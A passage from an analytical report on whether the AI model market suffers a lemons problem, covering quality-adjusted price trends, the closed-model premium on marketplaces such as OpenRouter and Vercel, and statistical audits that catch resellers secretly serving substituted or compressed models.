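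For the science questions, the 5.3-fold yearly fall in price is the product of factors of about 1.16 for margins, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for the remainder. For the mathematics problems, the factors are about 2.5, 1.43 and 3.3. The hardware factor looks about right, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. The margin factors are less reliable. Sellers charge the same price per token whichever test a model is taking, so competition shouldn't have more than twice as large an effect on one test as on the other, and much of that difference is probably noise.

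Other evidence does suggest that margins shrank. Du found a break in the price series in May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. In January 2025, DeepSeek sold a reasoning model for $0.55 while OpenAI charged $15 for its own, o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, because no firm could have sold reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. But the price alone can't rule out that DeepSeek had a cheaper design, accepted losses or sold a worse product.

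The factor of about three is a residual, so it includes any loss of quality that the benchmarks missed, along with real engineering improvements. Such a loss could enter this figure in at least two ways.

- A developer can train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch's 2026 article warns that heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, so part of the measured price fall may come from the choice of yardstick.
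- Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest price from any inference provider, but took the scores from Epoch's separate tests. If the cheapest provider was quietly running a degraded copy of the model, its low price would be matched with a score that its own copy might not have earned. The calculation would then record the degradation as algorithmic progress.

Still, hidden cuts probably don't explain most of the fall in prices. A single cut lowers the price once. To produce a threefold fall every year, sellers would have to remove another two-thirds of the cost each year without affecting the scores, and after three years they would be spending one twenty-seventh of the original amount. Customers would surely notice some of these cuts, for instance when code that passed a test kept failing at work. Some of the savings also have a public explanation. DeepSeek published the weights of a model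 that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to produce each token, so outsiders can inspect the design that makes it cheap.

Smaller cuts in quality could go undetected in these data. Suppose that each year sellers save 20 percent by lowering quality in ways that no benchmark detects. True progress on the science questions would then be a factor of about 2.6 a year instead of 3.2. The 90 percent confidence interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8, too wide to reveal the difference, even though the cuts would add up to a substantial loss for customers over several years.

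Price studies also miss changes to existing models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing a proprietary model's token price after launch. Most price falls come with new models. A developer that quietly weakened an old model would probably keep charging the same price, so the measured quality-adjusted price would not change.

### Flagship prices in 2026

By late 2026, the best models looked expensive next to the standard models of a year earlier. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that 2026 flagship at $10 and $50. The last column below combines the two prices in the three-to-one ratio that Epoch uses.

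| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21 | $168 | $57.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
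| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 | $4 |

Whether flagship prices rose over the year depends on which models count as equivalents. The combined price quadrupled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.2 also came in a Pro version that cost far more than Astra, and an OpenAI rate card lists Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol as plain "GPT-6". Under those names, the Pro and standard prices both fell. The same price list can show a rise or a fall, which is a good reason to compare prices at a fixed score instead of by product name.

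OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, a hundredth of Astra's price. Customers can pay half the standard rate for Astra if they wait, or double for faster answers. Since few people outside the company know how many customers choose each option, list prices don't show what the average customer pays.

A model with higher token prices does not necessarily cost more to use. OpenAI's promotional token prices for GPT-5.6 Sol were $4 and $20, less than half those of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Yet Willison (2026) quotes tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra cost about the same as Sol to run on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. Astra also matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

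Prices for the top models then came down. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's price of $10 and $50. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page announced $8 and $40 for the next version, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies' costs are unlikely to have fallen by exactly a fifth, so competition probably played a part. Google's prices rose instead. Google Cloud listed Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 until the end of November and at $4 and $20 from December 1, because a promotion ended. Neither the discount nor the increase reflected a change in the model's quality.

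### What the models could do at those prices

If AI companies had been making their products cheaper by making them visibly worse, the best models on sale would have stopped improving or declined. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

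*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures something closer to what a customer would buy. It gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. So between September and November the success rate of Anthropic's top public model more than doubled while its price per token fell by a fifth.

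Anthropic chose which tests to put on its product page. The page doesn't list what each freelance project cost to run, so the cost per finished project might have risen even though the token price fell. Nearly three in five projects still fell short of the professional's work. But the share that met that standard rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, which is too large a rise for these limitations to be hiding a decline.

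Developers also haven't obviously withdrawn their best products because buyers offered too little. Anthropic does restrict its Claude Mythos models to vetted customers in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, but probably because they could help people attack computer systems or build biological weapons. Anthropic cites those dangers as its reason for limiting what its public Fable models will do. On the one scientific research test for which Anthropic reports scores for both, Mythos 5.2 got 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 got 74.6 percent.

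The prices and test results together rule out a general collapse of visible quality among the leading developers. In late 2026, a customer could buy a given level of tested performance for much less than a year earlier, and could also buy a higher level than anyone was selling then. If the market had unraveled in the qualities that tests measure, at least one of those statements should be false.

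These figures are much weaker evidence against a decline in qualities that tests don't measure, such as the security of code that a client has already accepted. They are also much weaker evidence against a decline at companies that benchmark researchers rarely test. For example, a reseller that passes off GPT-6 Luna as GPT-6 Astra pays a hundredth as much per token, and the figures don't include its customers' losses.

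## Checking whether buyers still pay more for better models

To tell whether buyers still pay extra for quality, an investigator needs to know what customers bought, as well as list prices and test scores. A company can list an excellent model at a high price and sell very little of it.

AI companies publish little about their sales, so economists have turned to OpenRouter, an online marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models through a single account. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and the number of tokens it processes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines these figures, from July 2023 to December 2025, with records of which models individual firms used on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, up to June 2025. A later version with the same title, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (Demirer, Fradkin and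 Tadelis, 2026), uses only the OpenRouter data.

The working paper measured quality with an Artificial Analysis index that combines eight benchmarks into one score out of 100. The index doesn't capture strengths that these benchmarks miss.

### What buyers paid in 2025

Across 152 models, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 4 percent higher. Among models of similar age from the same developer, the increase was about 5 percent per point, so a model that scored 14 points higher than another cost roughly twice as much.

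However, scores alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices. Prices depended more on whether the model was open-weight or closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private. An open-weight model cost about 87 percent less than a closed model with the same score. The closed-model premium is the extra amount that buyers pay for the closed model.

Most customers paid the higher price for closed models. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open-weight models stayed below 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, but their more detailed figures put the share at about 25 percent in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent in December. Even at the August peak, closed models handled more than half of the tokens.

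The average price also held up throughout 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Since the price of a model with any given score was falling steeply, a steady average suggests that customers were moving to better models. Half of all tokens came from models scoring above 30 in January and above 44 by the end of the year. If buyers had stopped trying to tell good models from bad ones, the average price should have dropped toward that of the cheapest models.

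Few customers bought the best models, though. In December 2025 the top model scored above 70, but about 90% of tokens came from models scoring 60 or less. Buyers may not have been able to see what the best models would add, which would be a lemons problem, or their tasks may not have needed the best model, in which case they were right to save the money.

Comparing different kinds of work provides a little evidence. In late 2025, programmers used models with an average score of 51, while translation customers used models averaging 32. People who tune web pages to rank higher in search results paid $1.40 per million input tokens, while translation customers paid $0.17 and customers with legal questions paid $0.16. Programmers and web marketers can check their results more easily than people with legal questions, so buyers paid more where they could judge quality, as the lemons theory predicts.

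This evidence is weak. Translation may be easier for a cheap model, and a lot of legal work is sorting large piles of documents. Law firms that care about quality may also buy specialized products instead of using OpenRouter. To find out, an investigator would have to compare expert and inexpert buyers with the same legal task.

### Paying more for a lower score

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that many OpenRouter customers chose models that were both weaker and more expensive than an available alternative. From May to September 2025, closed models took about 80 percent of tokens and 96 percent of revenue. Their price averaged $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models. Yet the open-weight models that people used scored about 90 percent as high on the GPQA science questions. New open-weight models also caught up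 with the best closed ones within about 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

For example, Qwen 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 75 percent on the science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67 percent and cost $2.00. Qwen also did better on a coding test, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, Nagle and Yue estimated that open-weight models got 63 to 88 percent less use than closed ones.

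They then calculated what these choices cost. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model that an open-weight model beat on both price and score, and recalculated spending as if all of the closed model's tokens had gone to the better alternative. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the benchmark and the choice of replacement, with a median of 70.6 percent. Applied to an estimated $35.1 billion market for model access in 2025, the median gives a saving of $24.8 billion.

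The $24.8 billion is a rough upper estimate of what buyers wasted, for several reasons.

- A replacement had to win on only one benchmark at a time. A model that is better at science questions may be worse at the customer's own work.
- The calculation compares prices per token. If the replacement writes longer answers, the customer saves less.
- OpenRouter handles about 1 percent of the market or less, and its customers may not be typical.
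- The market estimate starts from $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, so it assumes that spending in the second half was about three times as high.
- Moving to another model takes work, and the calculation leaves this cost out.

Nagle and Yue also point out that some of these customers were using old models and could have saved money by moving to newer closed ones. That part of the waste has nothing to do with the choice between open and closed models.

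### Three explanations for the closed-model premium

Buyers may pay the closed-model premium because closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, because buyers trust a well-known name when they can't judge quality themselves, or because switching to another model is expensive. If closed models really are better, buyers can see quality well enough to pay for it. If buyers are paying for a name, hidden quality is a real problem and reputation is containing it. If switching costs explain the premium, it could persist through a long decline in quality, so it would be very weak evidence on whether the market is unraveling.

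**Unmeasured quality.** Closed models could be more reliable on long tasks or make fewer things up. On the website LM Arena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Nagle and Yue report that the open-weight models in use had Arena ratings averaging 97 percent of those of closed models. The expected share of votes depends on the difference between two ratings, not their ratio. At a rating of around 1,400, the gap is nearly 40 points, which means that the closed model wins roughly 55 votes in 100. This slight preference in ordinary conversation doesn't explain an eightfold difference in price, although a short conversation would not reveal a model that fails in the third hour of a programming job.

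**Reputation.** Buyers may pick a famous company because it has more to lose from cheating. Shapiro's formula gives the smallest premium that would keep such a company honest. Suppose a closed model costs $0.46 per million tokens to run (an invented figure) and its developer could secretly replace it with one that costs $0.23. If the interest rate is 10 percent and customers take a year to notice, honesty is more profitable than cheating at any price above about $0.48. The average closed model sold for $1.86, and at that price honesty would be more profitable even if customers had only a 1 in 750 chance of noticing the switch each month. So unless closed models cost nearly as much to run as they sell for, the premium is much larger than needed to protect quality that customers can eventually discover.

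Switching costs may keep buyers with a model, because firms adapt their instructions and software to its quirks. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Nagle says that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model, so leaving it is costly in the short run. The Azure records fit this explanation, since in mid-2025 about half of firms used only one model in a given month and most of the others did nearly all of their work with one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while rival companies' models lost hardly any customers. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even though OpenRouter makes switching easy.

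But many customers do switch. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to different AI models, and customers can change models with one line of code. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), three in five of its larger customers moved at least a quarter of their use between models from June to July 2026.

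An unplanned experiment on the gateway also counts against switching costs as an explanation. A US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic brought it back on July 1. Daily use soon returned to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. These new teams weren't tied to Fable 5 and chose it at full price, though many may already have been using other Anthropic models.

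Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. For each one, the table shows what a firm that now uses a closed model would do in four situations if that explanation accounted for the whole premium.

| Situation | Closed model is really better | Buyer is paying for a trusted name | Switching is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm tries both models on its own tasks with the names hidden, after adapting its instructions to each | Prefers the closed model | Has no preference | Has no preference |
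| The firm starts a new project from nothing | Buys the closed model | Buys the closed model | Buys the open-weight model |
| Somebody else pays the cost of moving | Stays | Stays | Moves |
| A company with a good name guarantees the open-weight model's results | Stays | Moves | Stays |

Until someone runs these tests, the best guess is that how much of the premium reflects quality, rather than reputation and habit, depends on the work. In July 2026, Vercel found that Anthropic collected more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. Customers for these agents find out fairly quickly whether the software works and can change models easily, so they are probably paying for quality. Reputation and habit probably explain more of the premium on conversation and general office work, where voters who don't know which model they are judging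 see little difference.

### Cheap tokens take over in 2026

Open-weight models overtook closed ones in token volume in 2026. Tunguz put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69 percent in June. Their share on Vercel's gateway rose from 11 percent in April to 36 percent in July, and Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports 56 percent for August.

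The steady average price of 2025 also did not last. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares one week in early January with one in mid-November. In the November week, customers bought 44 times as many tokens and spent 7.6 times as much, so the average price per token was 83 percent lower.

The average price can fall this far while sales of expensive models grow, so the drop isn't enough to show the collapse that the lemons theory predicts. If 13 percent of November's tokens sold at January's average price and the rest sold at a twentieth of it, the average would be down by 83 percent, even though sales at January's price would have risen almost sixfold.

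Vercel's figures suggest that something like this happened, at least until the summer. The average price on its gateway fell by 13.6 percent in July, but would have stayed about the same if customers had bought the same mix of models as in June. Customers added a lot of work on cheap models and kept paying for expensive ones. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) shows that in June open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending.

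Anthropic received 65 percent of July's spending and sold 30 percent of the tokens. Its average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. The increase doesn't mean that buyers were willing to pay more for the same difference in quality, because the mix of models sold also changed. Fable 5, an expensive model, had just returned, and other companies were selling more of their cheapest models.

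The premium for closed models has probably shrunk among the best models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60 percent as much. That is a 40 percent discount, compared with 87 percent in 2025, but the 2025 figure is an average over many models, while the September figure compares only two.

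At least part of the change came from open-weight developers charging more for better models. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in the summer of 2026 and sold them at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Customers bought enough of them that open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled in one month, to 8.6 percent. So buyers were paying extra for better models even from companies with much shorter track records than OpenAI or Google.

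OpenRouter's latest figures are less reassuring. Over the four weeks ending in mid-November, paid tokens rose by 39 percent while spending hardly changed. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their flagship prices by a fifth that month, which may be part of the reason. If spending on the best models fell for several more months without further price cuts, the case for a shrinking quality premium would be much stronger. OpenRouter's headline ranking can't show whether spending is falling because it counts tokens rather than spending. In early December, its *LLM Rankings* had a cheap DeepSeek model far ahead in first place and Claude Opus 5.5 in fourth, but a model can lead in tokens and bring in very little revenue.

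### Who has entered and who has left

The lemons theory also predicts that better sellers will leave. Demirer and colleagues' count of developers on OpenRouter can't show whether any left, because it includes every developer that had ever appeared there. The count rose from 43 in January 2025 to 85 in December. Nearly all the newcomers published their models' weights, and the number of closed developers stayed at 10 from April onward.

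OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives a more useful count of active models, which grew from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47. The number with a model that no competitor beat on both price and quality rose from 2 to 8 in three years. Some companies may have left even as the total grew, but if many of those with the best models had left, that last number should have fallen.

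Individual models do disappear quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of its tokens, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. But the replacements were usually better. For example, programmers moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to versions 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a possible exception. It was a fast, cheap coding model that won a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week of its release in August 2025, helped by a popular coding application that offered it free. If it had driven out better models, their use should have dropped. Instead, use of the other leading models continued on the same trend, so Grok seems mostly to have attracted new work.

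Google's loss of share in 2026 looks more like the first step of a lemons decline. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1 percent to a quarter. Google lost most heavily in consumer products such as personal assistants. The companies that build these assistants can test the models they buy, but their users mostly can't, so a company could save money on a worse model without losing customers right away. DeepSeek's model may also have been good enough, and Google's too expensive. Data on how many users quit their assistants after the switch would help distinguish these explanations.

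### Sales that marketplaces don't record

Large companies often buy directly from a developer, and these sales can differ greatly from those on OpenRouter. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed businesses in mid-2025 and put DeepSeek's share of their AI use at 1 percent. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's share peaked at about 20 percent that year. Vercel's figures also leave out discounts, because Vercel values every request at the list price.

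Firms can also run open-weight models on their own computers or rent them from a large cloud company. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) describes all existing measures of open-model use as "incredibly imprecise", partly because Amazon and Microsoft don't report open-model sales separately.

The biggest omission is probably consumer subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee whichever model answers a question, so no price per answer could reveal a shrinking premium. They are also less likely than OpenRouter's programmers to compare models before they buy. The premium's survival among programmers is therefore weak evidence about subscribers. An investigator would have to look at how many subscribers cancel, and whether they switch to a better service or stop paying for AI altogether.

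## Checking whether the model delivered is the model sold

Sales records show which model a customer ordered, but a different model may have written the answers. Model substitution is the closest thing in the AI market to selling a lemon, because the name on the price list stays the same whether customers get that model or a cheaper one. In one way it is worse than the used-car problem, because the seller can decide with each request whether to cheat.

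AI customers are better off than used-car buyers in another way, because they can compare what they are sold with the real thing. Genuine copies of a language model should all behave alike, whereas used cars differ from one another. Anyone with access to the real model can therefore ask it and the seller's version the same questions and compare the answers.

### When cheating pays

Suppose an inference provider charges $1.00 for a batch of work. The provider spends $0.80 to run the true model, or $0.50 to run a compressed copy, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. It earns $0.20 per batch if it is honest and $0.50 if it cheats. Cheating is more profitable unless the chance of getting caught times the value of the business the provider would then lose exceeds $0.30.

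A provider caught cheating loses profit on future sales. If customers always notice, cheating is unprofitable only when the provider would lose its honest profit on at least 1.5 future batches. That threshold rises to 15 batches if customers notice one time in ten, and to 150 if they notice one time in a hundred.

Shapiro's formula turns this into a minimum detection rate. If a provider sells one batch a month, expects to stay in business indefinitely and faces an interest rate of 10 percent a year, honesty pays when customers have at least a 1.2 percent chance of noticing cheating each month. A reseller with a one-in-ten chance of closing in any given month has less future profit to lose, so the minimum rises to about 18 percent. A reseller that can reopen under a new name may lose almost nothing when caught, in which case no detection rate is high enough to make honesty pay.

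So we should expect established providers to be mostly honest and short-lived resellers to cheat much more often.

### How an audit works

An audit compares a seller's answers with answers from a source that the auditor trusts.

1. The auditor obtains a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, this means downloading the published parameters and running them. For a closed model, it means buying access from the developer.
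2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the seller and the reference, many times each. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even the genuine model rarely gives the same long answer twice, and a single pair of answers proves nothing.
3. The auditor measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are.
4. Before looking at the result, the auditor sets a false-alarm rate. At a rate of 1 percent, about one honest seller in a hundred will fail.
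5. The auditor repeats the test on other days. The seller may start cheating later, and the developer may change the genuine model, so the reference needs fresh queries too.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this procedure into a formal statistical test. Their test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two seller answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and a seller answer. If the reference and the seller run the same model, the result should be close to zero.

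For example, suppose the prompt asks for a color. The genuine model answers "red" 80 percent of the time and "blue" 20 percent, while a substitute gives each answer half the time. Similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the genuine model match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two answers from the substitute match 50 percent of the time, and so do two answers drawn one from each model. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both sets of answers came from the genuine model, it would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

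For longer texts, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers agree. To check whether the statistic is too large to be due to chance, an auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the statistic, repeating this a thousand times. The seller fails the test if almost none of the random splits gives a value as large as the real one.

In simulations with an average of ten answers to each prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent across various alterations. Gao and colleagues then tried it on nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as sold by one company, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. (One of the three researchers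 is a co-founder of Together.)

A failed test doesn't prove that the seller was saving money. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the genuine model's, which a different randomness setting could explain. But they differed from the genuine model's answers about as much as another company's model would, and customers had no way of knowing. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that could alter the answers.

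### Substitutions that are hard to see in the text

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) evaluated several text-only tests against sellers who try to avoid detection, and most of the tests did badly.

- They trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its own compressed copy. The classifiers were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, although in earlier work the same method had told different models apart 98 percent of the time.
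- Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a seller can add a hidden instruction telling it to give another name.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. On a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its compressed copy 77.8 percent.
- Model equality testing lost its power when the seller mixed genuine and compressed answers. With 20 percent of the answers coming from the compressed copy, it flagged the seller about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest one.

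One reason for these failures is that outputs also differ among honest sellers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, with the models set to pick the most likely word every time, which should remove randomness. The services' outputs still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own computers, probably because hardware and software vary.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each answer by using the genuine model to score it. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the seller and 100 from a local copy of the real model, then uses the local copy to score all 101 by how predictable their words are. If the seller is serving the real model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101. Over 100 prompts, the seller's ranks should be evenly spread, and the seller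 fails the test if they cluster.

This test needs only one answer per prompt, so the auditor can use ordinary questions that a dishonest seller would struggle to recognize as a test. But it works only for open-weight models, since the auditor must run the real model. It also misses mild compression. Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. For copies that store each parameter in 4 bits, the average was between 39 and 64 percent, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies, it was 5 percent for two models, about the rate at which an honest seller would fail, and 13 percent for a third.

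The substitutions that are hardest to detect often do the least harm, because a customer loses little if a compressed copy gives nearly the same answers as the original. One exception is the compressed copy of the smaller Llama 3 8B, which scored 15 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 20 percent for the original.

It is more worrying when a seller sends a small share of requests to a much worse model. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the hard and economically relevant case, because the seller saves money while most answers stay genuine. In simulations in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), auditors could detect cheap substitutes 95 percent of the time only once the seller had rerouted 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes similar in quality to the original, the range was 22 to 55 percent. A seller that reroutes one request in ten would therefore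 probably pass a single audit, though repeated audits might catch it.

Stronger checks depend on the seller's cooperation. Some sellers return the probability that the model gave to each word, which Cai and colleagues consider the best software evidence. Secure hardware can go further by certifying which model a computer is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the computer's output by less than 3 percent.

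### Accusing honest sellers

A test that can detect small differences can also flag harmless ones as fraud. In one of Zhu and colleagues' audits, model equality testing flagged a service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21 percent of the time.

Hidden instructions are a more common problem. Many sellers add a system prompt (text the model reads before the customer's question), which changes how the model writes. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. It proposes looking instead at which tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, a model chooses when it works as an agent. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

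Fang and colleagues instead identify a model by its errors on facts at the edge of its knowledge. A model asked for an obscure number may give the same wrong answer every time, while other models give different ones. These errors mostly persist when the model's instructions change. In a trial with five models and six ordinary setups, such as a customer-support role, their test detected all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the endpoints that served the advertised model. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 such endpoints, and LLMmap, a test that matches answers to a library of known models, wrongly flagged 19 of 30. These results may favor Fang and colleagues' method because they ran the comparison themselves, but the gap is very large.

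False alarms matter most when few sellers cheat. Suppose an auditor tests 100 sellers, 10 of whom cheat, and catches 9 of the cheaters. If 5 percent of honest sellers also fail, four or five accusations are false, about a third of the total. In Fang and colleagues' tests, LLMmap wrongly rejected 5 of 16 honest endpoints even with no added instructions. At that rate, about 28 honest sellers would fail and three in four accusations would be false.

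### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to customers in some countries, including China, so unofficial resellers sell them access instead. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research center, audited some of these resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*.

They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these projects, 92 used paid access to language models, 21 of them through an unofficial reseller. They then searched public code for the resellers' web addresses, which turned up more papers and then more resellers, for a total of 17 resellers and 187 papers. Fifteen of the 17 resellers seemed to be run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and two had already closed.

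Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models from each of three popular resellers in depth between September and December 2025. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 percent right when bought from Google and about 37 percent when bought from any of the three resellers. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. On competition mathematics, one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official version. Another reseller's models averaged within about 3 points of the official scores across the mathematics and science tests.

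LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83 percent, to a model other than the one advertised. This rate comes from only three resellers, although *AgentProv* cites it as if it covered all 17.

These results show that customers often got something other than the official product, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate substitution. The 47-point gap meant that customers got a much worse product, but a shared technical fault, such as a wrong setting or a prompt cut short, seems more likely than cheating. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap identity check at all three resellers, and their versions got almost the same number of questions right, between 466 and 475 out of 1,273. Three companies each cheating in their own way would be unlikely to get such similar scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same kinds of technical cause.

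In four of the 11 failed identity checks, LLMmap's best match was a model that officially costs more than the one ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A cheating reseller would usually have no reason to supply a more expensive model, although one was charging seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have supplied the newer version at a profit. At two resellers, the closest match for GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but mathematics scores fell only moderately. A model that small would probably have done far worse. LLMmap picks the closest match from a library of 60 models, so it can correctly detect a change but misidentify the replacement.

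The estimated rate of substitution depends heavily on how often LLMmap flags genuine endpoints as false. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled trial, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine endpoints and caught 95 percent of false ones. With those rates, 11 failures out of 24 would mean that about 47 percent of the endpoints were false. The estimate drops to about 23 percent with the false-alarm rate that Fang and colleagues measured. Even 23 percent is a high rate of substitution for a market whose customers include academic researchers.

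Fang and colleagues' own audit covered 42 endpoints at 11 resellers, and 12 failed. Ten of the 12 were sold as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the worst case, answers from a reseller's version of Opus differed from the reference on 48 percent of the test questions, while the genuine model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 4 percent. All the endpoints sold as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed.

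The incentive to cheat explains only part of this pattern. Opus was the most expensive model in the study, so replacing it saves the most money. But Sonnet cost only a little more than GPT-5.4, and 3 of 11 Sonnet endpoints failed while no GPT-5.4 endpoint did. Perhaps genuine Claude access is harder for resellers to get.

BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found far less substitution. Over two weeks in April, BazaarLink tested 171 endpoints and found some sign of substitution in 10. Of the 149 endpoints with enough data, two showed such signs repeatedly. BazaarLink is a vendor with a commercial interest in how customers see this market. It also ran fewer than four tests per endpoint on average, so it could easily have missed a seller that substituted the model for only some requests.

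| Audit | Sellers | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | Nine inference providers | 31 | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Eleven resellers | 42 | 12 (29%) |
| BazaarLink, April 2026 | Resale market | 171 | 10 (6%) with any sign, 2 of 149 with repeated signs |

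The table can't show whether substitution is becoming more or less common, because each audit used a different test on different sellers. The audits also don't give a rate for the whole market. Zhang and colleagues chose resellers that academics used, and a popular reseller might be better than average because its customers return, or more tempted to cheat because it has so many customers.

### Paying for tokens that never arrived

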